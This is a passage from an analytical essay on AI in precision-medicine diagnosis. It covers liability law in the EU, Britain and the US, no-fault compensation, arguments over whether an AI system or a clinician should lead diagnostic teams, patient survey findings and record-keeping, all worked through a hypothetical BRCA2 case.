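The second presumption links the directive to the AI Act. If Article 14 applies to the system by then, a design that prevented effective oversight could count as a breach of a safety requirement. The patient would have to show that Article 14 was meant to prevent her kind of injury. She could probably do so, because the article aims to reduce risks to health.

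The law also helps patients who face excessive difficulty proving their case because the technology is so complex. If such a patient shows that the system was probably defective, or that a defect probably caused her harm, the court must presume whatever she can't fully prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that her board had read the letter separately and recommended olaparib anyway.

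She might still lose. One omission doesn't prove a defect, because no summary can include everything, and courts will have to decide what error rate people are entitled to expect. The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though some member states restrict this defence. If the company controlled a later update, it generally can't avoid liability by arguing that the update introduced the defect.

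The directive could protect clinicians too. A manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same even if someone else also contributed to the harm, so the company couldn't reduce her compensation by arguing that the oncologist should have noticed the problem. The company might then try to recover part of the money from the oncologist's hospital under national law. A hospital that developed its own AI system could count as the manufacturer and be liable even if it wasn't negligent.

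| Who the BRCA2 patient sues in the EU | What she must prove | Her main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The oncologist | He failed to take reasonable care and this harmed her | He may never have had the letter |
| The hospital | Its staff were negligent, or it chose or ran the system carelessly | The evidence is inside the hospital |
| The manufacturer | The system was defective and the defect harmed her | Courts haven't decided how many omissions are too many |

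The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 governs product liability. That Act predates modern software, and it is unclear whether it covers a program that a hospital downloads or uses online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act.

American product liability law varies by state, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Federal regulation can also block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's most rigorous review. Most AI devices reach the market through an easier review, which requires substantial equivalence to an existing device and doesn't usually give manufacturers the same protection. The manufacturer of software that isn't regulated as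 a device can't use FDA approval as a defense, but it can argue that it designed the product for a clinician to check.

### Enterprise liability and no-fault compensation

Enterprise liability is one of two reforms that would spare patients from having to work out which person or program made the mistake. One organisation, usually the hospital, pays for harm from its service, whichever clinician or supplier caused it. Only the stricter versions remove the need to prove that somebody in the enterprise was negligent. The hospital can then recover money from the supplier, and is much better placed to do so than a patient.

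Under no-fault compensation, a fund or insurer pays patients who suffer certain kinds of injury, without requiring proof of negligence. New Zealand does this for injuries from medical treatment. In France, a national office, ONIAM, compensates some serious medical accidents where nobody was at fault. Renner and colleagues suggest considering whether ONIAM should also pay for harm from wrong AI results if France ever allows screening without a professional reviewing every case.

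The two reforms give hospitals different reasons to prevent errors. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI system for 10,000 cases a year, and the system's errors seriously injure five patients, each of whom would be due £200,000 in compensation. An extra check would cost £40 per case, or £400,000 a year, and prevent three of the injuries. This would save £600,000 in compensation, so the check would be worth its cost even without counting the suffering it prevents.

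Under strict enterprise liability, the £400,000 check saves the hospital the full £600,000, leaving it £200,000 ahead. If the hospital pays only for negligence, and only one in five injured patients wins a claim, the check saves it an average of £120,000, leaving it £280,000 worse off. Under a national no-fault fund that charges every hospital the same fee, the hospital pays £400,000 and saves nothing, because the £600,000 saving goes to the fund. Fees that rise with a hospital's injury record would partly correct this, but serious injuries may be too rare in one hospital for its record to be reliable.

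Under enterprise liability, the hospital pays all the damages, so it may avoid patients with complicated diseases or refuse to adopt an AI system that would do more good than harm. The hospital also can't fix a supplier's model, so it needs a contract that lets it recover the cost of defects. A small clinic might not have the bargaining power to get one.

No-fault schemes compensate more patients with less dispute, so they are attractive for errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Administrators must still decide whether the treatment caused the injury, which can be hard in precision medicine because the patient was already ill and a wrong diagnosis may cause harm years later. Under such a scheme, Williams would not have needed to prove that the laboratory's mistake was merely administrative, but administrators would still have had to decide whether a different report would have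 saved her son.

She also wouldn't learn what went wrong from compensation alone. In New Zealand, where patients generally can't sue for compensation, a separate Health and Disability Commissioner can investigate complaints about care. An AI scheme would need a similar body with the power to demand prompts and logs from suppliers as well as records from hospitals.

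## The arguments over who should lead

In most places, the law leaves the final decision in a case like the BRCA2 patient's to a licensed professional. Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals shows that governments can make exceptions, so current law doesn't settle who ought to lead.

AI leadership here means that an AI system runs the case and its conclusion takes effect, whether or not a clinician can override it. Clinician leadership means that a clinician has the authority to decide, no matter how much of the preparation is done by software. Several of the arguments for each option support giving the AI system or the clinician only some of the leader's jobs.

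### The case for an AI leader

The case has four premises:

1. No person can take in all the evidence in a precision medicine case, but an AI system can.
2. An AI system judges similar cases more consistently than people do.
3. Specialists are scarce, so the real alternative to an AI-led team is often no team.
4. If an AI system becomes more accurate than clinicians, letting them overrule it harms patients.

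The amount of evidence is a problem because a tumour can have hundreds of molecular changes. For inherited nerve and muscle diseases, Zhang and colleagues note that interpretation often requires geneticists, neurologists and laboratory specialists to work together, which is expensive and hard to standardise across hospitals.

Defenders of human teams can answer that teams exist because nobody can know everything, and each member needs to understand only one part. But someone still has to combine the parts, and meetings often do this badly. In the filmed English cancer meetings, for example, the expected professions rarely all spoke. An AI system that had read every document could have connected the counsellor's letter to the variant report. This is a good reason to let an AI system assemble the evidence and draft a conclusion. It isn't yet a reason to let the system decide, just as a junior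 doctor shouldn't decide merely because she is the only one who has read the whole file.

Consistency also counts in favour of AI, since software doesn't tire towards the end of a long meeting. But GPT-4o often changed its recommendation when researchers gave it the same case again. Gemini 3 Pro changed its recommendation much less often, so this problem may fade.

A more lasting worry is that a consistent AI system makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose the boards at 100 hospitals each get 5% of cases wrong for different reasons, while an AI system that they could all use gets 2% wrong. The AI system would harm fewer patients, but they might all be the same kind of patient, such as those whose relatives' results are in letters. A second opinion from another hospital wouldn't help them, because it would come from the same software. On the other hand, one update could correct the mistake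 at all 100 hospitals, whereas each board's mistakes would have to be corrected separately. Whether shared errors are worse than scattered ones therefore depends on whether anyone is checking for them.

The best argument for AI leadership is that specialists are scarce, so an AI system doesn't have to be better than them, only better than the care patients would otherwise get. *Artificial intelligence in genomic medicine* points out that AI tools are always available, usually cheap and little affected by where the patient lives. In an invented example, a region has 1,000 patients a year. Its specialist team can discuss 300 of them and gets 90% right. The other 700 see a general doctor, who gets 60% right. An AI system would get 75% right.

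correct diagnoses now = 300 × 0.90 + 700 × 0.60 = 690

correct diagnoses if the AI system handles the 700 = 300 × 0.90 + 700 × 0.75 = 795

The AI system is much less accurate than the team, but 105 more patients get the right diagnosis.

Those 700 patients would have nobody to notice the system's mistakes, and the health service might use the system's low cost as a reason never to hire more specialists. The service could reduce these risks by giving the AI's draft to the general doctor, who would send doubtful cases to the specialist team. Patients would get much of the benefit, and a clinician would still be in charge. The shortage of specialists therefore justifies using AI widely, but it justifies letting AI lead only where no suitable clinician can review the draft in time.

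The argument from accuracy starts from the duty to use the best information available. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* suggests that once clinicians treat an AI system as the expert, they will find it hard to justify ignoring its advice. A reviewer who improves a weak system's results can make a very accurate system's results slightly worse.

Clinicians can object that a system that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular patient, and that they may have information it lacks. This justifies some overrides but not all. A hospital could let clinicians override a proven system if they can point to missing evidence or a wrong input, and have them ask for a second opinion if they merely disagree. This would keep the most useful overrides and prevent many harmful ones.

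The premise that an AI system is more accurate also remains unproven for integrated diagnosis. Most tumour board studies have measured how often an AI system agrees with the board, so they can't show that it is more accurate. Accuracy is much less clearly defined for a treatment plan than for a diagnosis.

### The case for a clinician

The case for clinician leadership also has four premises:

1. The right plan depends on what the patient values.
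2. AI systems are least proven in hard cases, where leadership matters most.
3. Hospitals owe patients a person who can answer for a decision.
4. Whoever has the authority to decide should also be accountable.

With an even chance that her variant is harmful, the BRCA2 patient might accept the risk of severe anaemia to try olaparib, while another woman with the same results might not. Data on other patients can't show which of them is right.

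Clinicians don't always respect this, however. Most of the meeting discussions that Cancer Research UK studied covered only the patient's cancer. An AI system could ask every patient what matters to them and put the answer at the top of the summary. But patients may need a conversation before they know what they want. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a study at the university hospital in Liège, Belgium, a radiation oncologist said that patients can feel lost when they have to choose between two equally valid options.

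This argument supports giving the patient authority over the plan, with a clinician's help. It isn't a reason to give anyone authority to decide whether the variant causes disease, so it does little to show that a clinician should make the final decision on the diagnosis.

The premise about hard cases is more relevant to diagnosis. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, which covers cancers such as those of the ovary and womb, says that AI systems match boards more easily in early, straightforward disease. Recurrent and advanced cancers need human review because of earlier treatments, organ function, symptoms and the patient's goals. Physicians in the Liège study saw AI as most useful in diagnostic grey zones, where they also trusted it least. One radiologist complained that the software always gives an answer and never indicates when it can't determine one.

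That complaint doesn't apply to every system, since TumorBoard can withhold a recommendation. Experts also disagree about hard cases, so an AI system that is unproven on them isn't necessarily worse than a board. A hospital can test this without giving the system any authority, by running it alongside the board and tracking patients' outcomes. Until someone has done this, the uncertainty is a good reason to leave hard cases to clinicians.

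Patients in Liège wanted an identifiable person to be responsible. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The patients were also more forgiving of physicians' errors than of AI errors, apparently in part because a physician could explain what had happened.

A doctor who spent two minutes approving a draft may have less to say about it than the LLM that wrote it, but the doctor, unlike the LLM, can face the consequences of a mistake. A laboratory director or medical director could face them as well as the oncologist. Hospitals must therefore provide a person who can answer for the diagnosis, but that person doesn't have to lead the team.

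Putting authority and accountability together seems fair, and physicians in Liège felt it was unfair to separate them. They expected to be held accountable for systems they didn't design or control. One radiologist thought the software wasn't worth its price if radiologists still had to supervise everything and take responsibility.

Medicine already separates making a decision from answering for it, though. In England's blood cancer services, the director answers for the reports, which is fair because the director can change how the service works. A better principle would be that people should answer only for what they can influence, and that everyone with power over a decision should answer for it. It rules out blaming an oncologist for a conclusion he couldn't check. It would let an AI system make the decision, provided the hospital could test, correct and suspend it and accepted responsibility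 for its conclusions.

Some clinicians' reasons for wanting the final say have little to do with patients. Physicians interviewed for *Many roads lead to Rome* were willing to delegate many tasks to AI but wanted to keep final responsibility. The only reason some gave was that they liked being in control. Others said a physician must always know what is going on, which is a better reason only if the physician does know.

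### Which objections better models would remove

Some objections to AI leadership are about how well current systems work, and a better system could remove them. Others would apply even to a system that never made a mistake.

| Objection to AI leadership | Would a better model remove it? |
|---|---|
| It gives different answers to the same case | Largely |
| It invents findings or leaves out evidence it has | Largely, but hospitals would still have to test for omissions |
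| It is unproven in hard cases | Yes, if trials that follow patients show good results |
| It doesn't know what nobody wrote down | Partly, because it could interview the patient but someone may still have to examine her |
| It makes the same mistake at every hospital | Partly, because it would make fewer mistakes but hospitals would still share them |
| Clinicians may lose the skill to check it | No, and they may get even less practice |
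| It has no right to choose which risks the patient takes | No |
| It can't bear the consequences of a mistake | No, so a person or organisation has to |

People who object only to the AI's error rate should be willing to say what rate would change their minds. If they keep raising the standard as models improve, error rates probably aren't their real objection. Naming a rate isn't necessary for people who object because the choice belongs to the patient.

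The objections that would remain are mostly about treatment plans and accountability, and they are weaker for a narrow diagnostic task if someone answers for the result. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary that favours AI "teammates" over AI doctors, accepts autonomous AI for low-risk, high-volume tasks such as reporting normal chest X-rays, but rejects it for complex, high-stakes diagnoses and treatments. High stakes are a good reason to demand better evidence, but they don't by themselves favour a clinician. If an AI system were reliably better at classifying BRCA2 variants, the harm a wrong classification could do would be a reason to use it.

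### What patients prefer

Most patients want doctors to use AI but keep the final decision. The largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), covered 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries in 2023. Of these, 12,652 answered a question about who should make a diagnosis if AI and doctors were about equally accurate.

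| Preferred arrangement | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% |
| Both, with doctors making the final decision | 72.9% |
| Both, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Both, with AI making the final decision | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

The hospitals surveyed whoever was willing to answer, so these percentages may not represent patients in general. Healthier patients were more open to AI. About 50% of those in very good health would trust a highly accurate AI system with a vital decision, compared with 26% of those in very poor health, who are more likely to need a precision medicine team.

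Smaller studies have mostly had similar results. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reviewed nine studies on this question and found that most patients preferred a doctor who uses AI, though some would trust AI alone if it were more accurate. In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, a focus group study, all but one participant wanted AI only as a tool for an experienced physician.

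Most patients in one survey thought the doctor's diagnosis should prevail when a doctor and an AI disagree. *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* reports that, of 229 patients at one centre, 153 chose the doctor's diagnosis and six chose the AI's, while 56 were undecided and 14 didn't answer.

These answers might change if patients knew that the AI system was better. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,000 US adults. Each respondent saw six pairs of imaginary visits about a rash and chose one visit from each pair. All the visits used AI, but they differed in how accurate it was, whether a clinician was present and who had approved the system.

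| Change to the visit | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clinician present instead of absent | 18.4 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner instead of worse | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist instead of worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI approved by the FDA | 11.1 |
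| AI certified by the local hospital | 7.8 |

Accuracy seems to matter more than a clinician's presence when the best AI system is compared with a bad one, a difference of 32.5 points. But moving from an AI system as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician there. Respondents wanted both, and they were asked about a rash, which is much less frightening than cancer.

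AI can also reduce trust in the doctor who uses it. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 1,185 US adults in 2024 about six medical decisions. Respondents trusted a doctor's recommendation most if the doctor worked alone, less if the doctor used a simple risk calculator and least if the doctor used AI. But when they had to choose, more preferred a doctor with a calculator than a doctor working alone or one with AI. They had read in the survey that a calculator's results are easy to explain and that AI's results can't always be explained, which may have influenced their answers.

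*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* cites an experiment in which people were offered a free stress diagnosis. 40% signed up when a human would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, even though both groups read that the accuracy was the same. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* reports that people preferred less accurate information from a doctor to more accurate information from AI alone. But its text and figure caption label the two options in opposite ways, so the result is uncertain.

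People may not act the way their survey answers suggest. *Artificial intelligence in genomic medicine* cites a poll in which 17% of adults, and 25% of those under 30, used AI chatbots for health advice at least monthly. These people evidently don't always wait for a doctor, though asking a chatbot a question is a much smaller step than letting it settle a cancer diagnosis. Most of the surveys are also from 2024 or earlier, before patients could have tried current systems.

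These preferences are a good reason to give patients access to a clinician who can explain and change the plan, but a weaker reason to give a clinician the final decision on every technical step, because few of the surveys asked about those steps. Patients also differ in how much they want to know. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 participants thought it important to help decide whether their care involved AI. Some patients in Liège saw AI as the doctor's own tool and felt no need to hear about it.

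### Ways to share leadership

In the most popular compromise, an AI system coordinates and a clinician decides. *Artificial Intelligence and Genomic Data Analysis* recommends something close to this for genetics. AI would rank variants and gather the evidence for classifying them, while clinicians, molecular geneticists and multidisciplinary teams would supervise the final decisions. This division fits the arguments well because it gives AI the work that no person has time for and leaves the choices that depend on the patient to people.

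The weakness of this compromise is that the AI system could still determine the conclusion by choosing which evidence to include, unless the team can see what it left out. The compromise could also become harmful if the AI system became much more accurate than the clinicians. The hospital could then allow diagnostic overrides only when there was new evidence or a detected error, while the patient and her doctor would still decide on treatment.

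A genetic counsellor or clinical scientist could lead when the main question is genetic. For example, the BRCA2 patient's healthy daughter may want to know whether she is at risk, but she has no tumour for an oncologist to treat. The scientist knows how strong the evidence about the variant is, and the counsellor knows which relatives have it. Either is better placed than the oncologist to decide what evidence the team still needs.

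The lead could also change during one patient's care. For the BRCA2 patient, a scientist might lead until the team had classified the variant, the oncologist while choosing a treatment, and the counsellor when the patient's relatives needed advice. The counsellor's letter would have been harder to overlook if the counsellor had been leading when the team combined the evidence.

A counsellor can't prescribe olaparib, and in some countries only doctors may provide genetic counselling. But a leader doesn't have to do every job, and many of a chair's duties don't require a medical licence. Status may be a bigger obstacle, since a counsellor can't lead if the surgeons ignore her. The hospital could give her written authority to delay a decision that relies on a variant until someone has answered her question. Information can also be lost each time the leader changes, so the record should always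 name the current leader.

Counsellors are scarce too, so AI could help by drafting family trees and searching for new evidence. The public may accept this. *Analysis of public perceptions on the use of artificial intelligence*, an Australian study of genomic medicine, found generally positive views, and participants expected benefits that included savings in time and cost.

A third proposal is to make the hospital accountable whoever leads. It has more control over the rate of mistakes than any of its clinicians, and a patient can find it more easily than whoever wrote a prompt. But everyone inside the hospital could then use its accountability to avoid answering for their own actions. To prevent this, the hospital could answer to the patient first and then establish who had done what, so that an oncologist who ignored a letter on his desk would still have to explain himself.

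A hospital can be accountable for the diagnosis whether an AI system, an oncologist or a counsellor leads the team, so institutional accountability doesn't settle who should lead. It does remove one bad reason for choosing a clinician, which is that the hospital needs someone to blame.

### The BRCA2 case under the five arrangements

An AHRQ table helps to divide responsibility by listing what the patient, the clinician and the AI system each contribute to a diagnostic team. The clinician, for example, reviews the system's safety and reliability, brings the patient's values into the plan and regularly evaluates how the team is working. The table has no column for the hospital, the laboratory or the developer.

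A summary from the American Medical Association covers more of these parties, describing responsibilities for developers, the "deployers" who introduce a system, and its users. These include monitoring the system over time, agreeing on how to enforce accountability, and having both the authority and the ability to override the system. Kathleen Blake, who helped write the underlying essay, says most of these responsibilities belong to more than one party. That is realistic, but a hospital still has to decide whom to call when something goes wrong.

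The table below suggests which people should be responsible for each step of the BRCA2 case. Many countries' laws would not allow all of it. "Who answers" means who must explain the decision and correct any mistakes, regardless of who pays compensation.

| Step | Arrangement | Who acts | Who can stop it | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant call (classifying the variant) | AI prepares, or AI coordinates | Clinical scientist | Second scientist | Scientist who signs, and the laboratory |
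| | AI recommends | Scientist, using the AI's draft | Second scientist | Scientist who signs, and the laboratory |
| | AI decides, clinician may override | AI system | Scientist, before the report goes out | Laboratory director |
| | AI decides alone | AI system | Nobody in this case, though the director can suspend the system | Laboratory director |
| Family history | AI prepares | Counsellor | Patient, by refusing to share it | Counsellor for accuracy, oncologist for getting it to the team |
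| | The other four | Counsellor, prompted by the AI system | Patient, by refusing to share it | Counsellor for accuracy, hospital for getting it to the team |
| Synthesis (the integrated diagnosis) | AI prepares, or AI coordinates | Board | Chair, if any member objects | Specialist who signs |
| | AI recommends | Board, using the AI's draft | Chair, if any member objects | Specialist who signs |
| | AI decides, clinician may override | AI system | Named specialist, within a set time | Medical director, and the specialist if she had the time and evidence to intervene |
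| | AI decides alone | AI system | Nobody in this case, though the medical director can suspend the system | Medical director |
| Plan | AI prepares, coordinates or recommends | Oncologist and patient, advised by the board | Oncologist or patient | Oncologist |
| | AI decides, clinician may override | AI system | Oncologist or patient | Medical director, and the oncologist if he had the time and evidence to intervene |
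| | AI decides alone | AI system | Patient, by refusing treatment | Medical director |
| Telling the patient | All five | Oncologist, with the counsellor for family results | Patient, by asking not to know | Oncologist |
| Later reclassification | AI prepares | Scientist | Second scientist | Laboratory for the new report, hospital for contacting the patient |
| | AI coordinates or recommends | Scientist, after an alert from the AI system | Second scientist | Laboratory for the new report, hospital for contacting the patient |
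| | AI decides, clinician may override | AI system | Scientist, before the new report goes out | Laboratory for the new report, hospital for contacting the patient |
| | AI decides alone | AI system | Nobody in this case | Laboratory for the new report, hospital for contacting the patient |

Suppose the counsellor's letter arrives the day after the team concludes that the variant is likely pathogenic. If the AI system only prepares cases, the counsellor has to call the chair or the oncologist, who can reopen the case. If the system coordinates, it should alert them itself. If it recommends, it should also draft a new conclusion for the board.

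If the AI system decides subject to override, the named specialist can intervene only if she hears about the letter before the patient starts taking olaparib. A right to override that expires in an hour would be of little use here. If the AI system decides alone, the letter can affect the decision only if the system automatically re-evaluates the case when new evidence arrives. The patient can refuse the drug, but she has no reason to if she thinks the diagnosis is certain.

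Variant reclassification needs the clearest agreement in advance, because the laboratory and the hospital may each expect the other to act. Their contract should state who looks for new evidence, how often, and who contacts the patient. An AI system could check every stored variant each month, but someone would still have to find patients who have moved or changed doctors.

### What the team must record

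The people in the last column can answer for a decision only if they can find out how the team reached it. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan argue that a guideline-based AI system can strengthen accountability by showing its rules, its sources and how it applied them to the patient, so that others can challenge its recommendation.

Suppose the AI's summary leaves out the counsellor's letter, but the counsellor speaks up and the board rejects the draft. The record should include:

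| What to record | Entry for the BRCA2 patient |
|---|---|
| Evidence used | The variant, pathology and scan reports, with their dates and versions |
| Evidence available but left out | The counsellor's letter |
| AI version | The model, its instructions and settings, and the edition of any guideline it used |
| AI output | "Likely pathogenic", exactly as the board saw it, and whether members had already formed their own view |
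| Dissent | The counsellor objected because two older relatives have the variant but have never had cancer |
| Decision and reason | The board overrode the draft and classified the variant as uncertain, because the family evidence lowered the probability to 0.50 |
| People | Who took part, who led, who signed and who will tell the patient |
| Reasons to reopen the case | New evidence about the variant, and the name of whoever will check for it |

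The hospital has to keep the LLM's output as well as the model's name, because the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time someone complains, and an LLM can give different answers to the same question. It also has to keep the instructions, because an investigator who had only the output would not discover that the system ignored letters to families.

The board should give a one-line reason for every important decision, whether it accepts or rejects the draft, so that accepting isn't easier. Software can record the documents, versions and times, so members have to write only their reasons and any dissent. Even that may be too much for a board with two minutes per patient, which is another reason to spend less time on routine cases.

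The hospital should keep these entries for as long as it keeps the patient's medical record, not just for the AI Act's six-month minimum. Hospitals that use the same system should also pool their records of overrides, since a fault may be too rare for a single hospital to notice.

A complete record will include information about people who are not the hospital's patients, such as the test results of the woman's aunts. The hospital should therefore limit who can open the family evidence and remove names before it sends examples of errors to the supplier.
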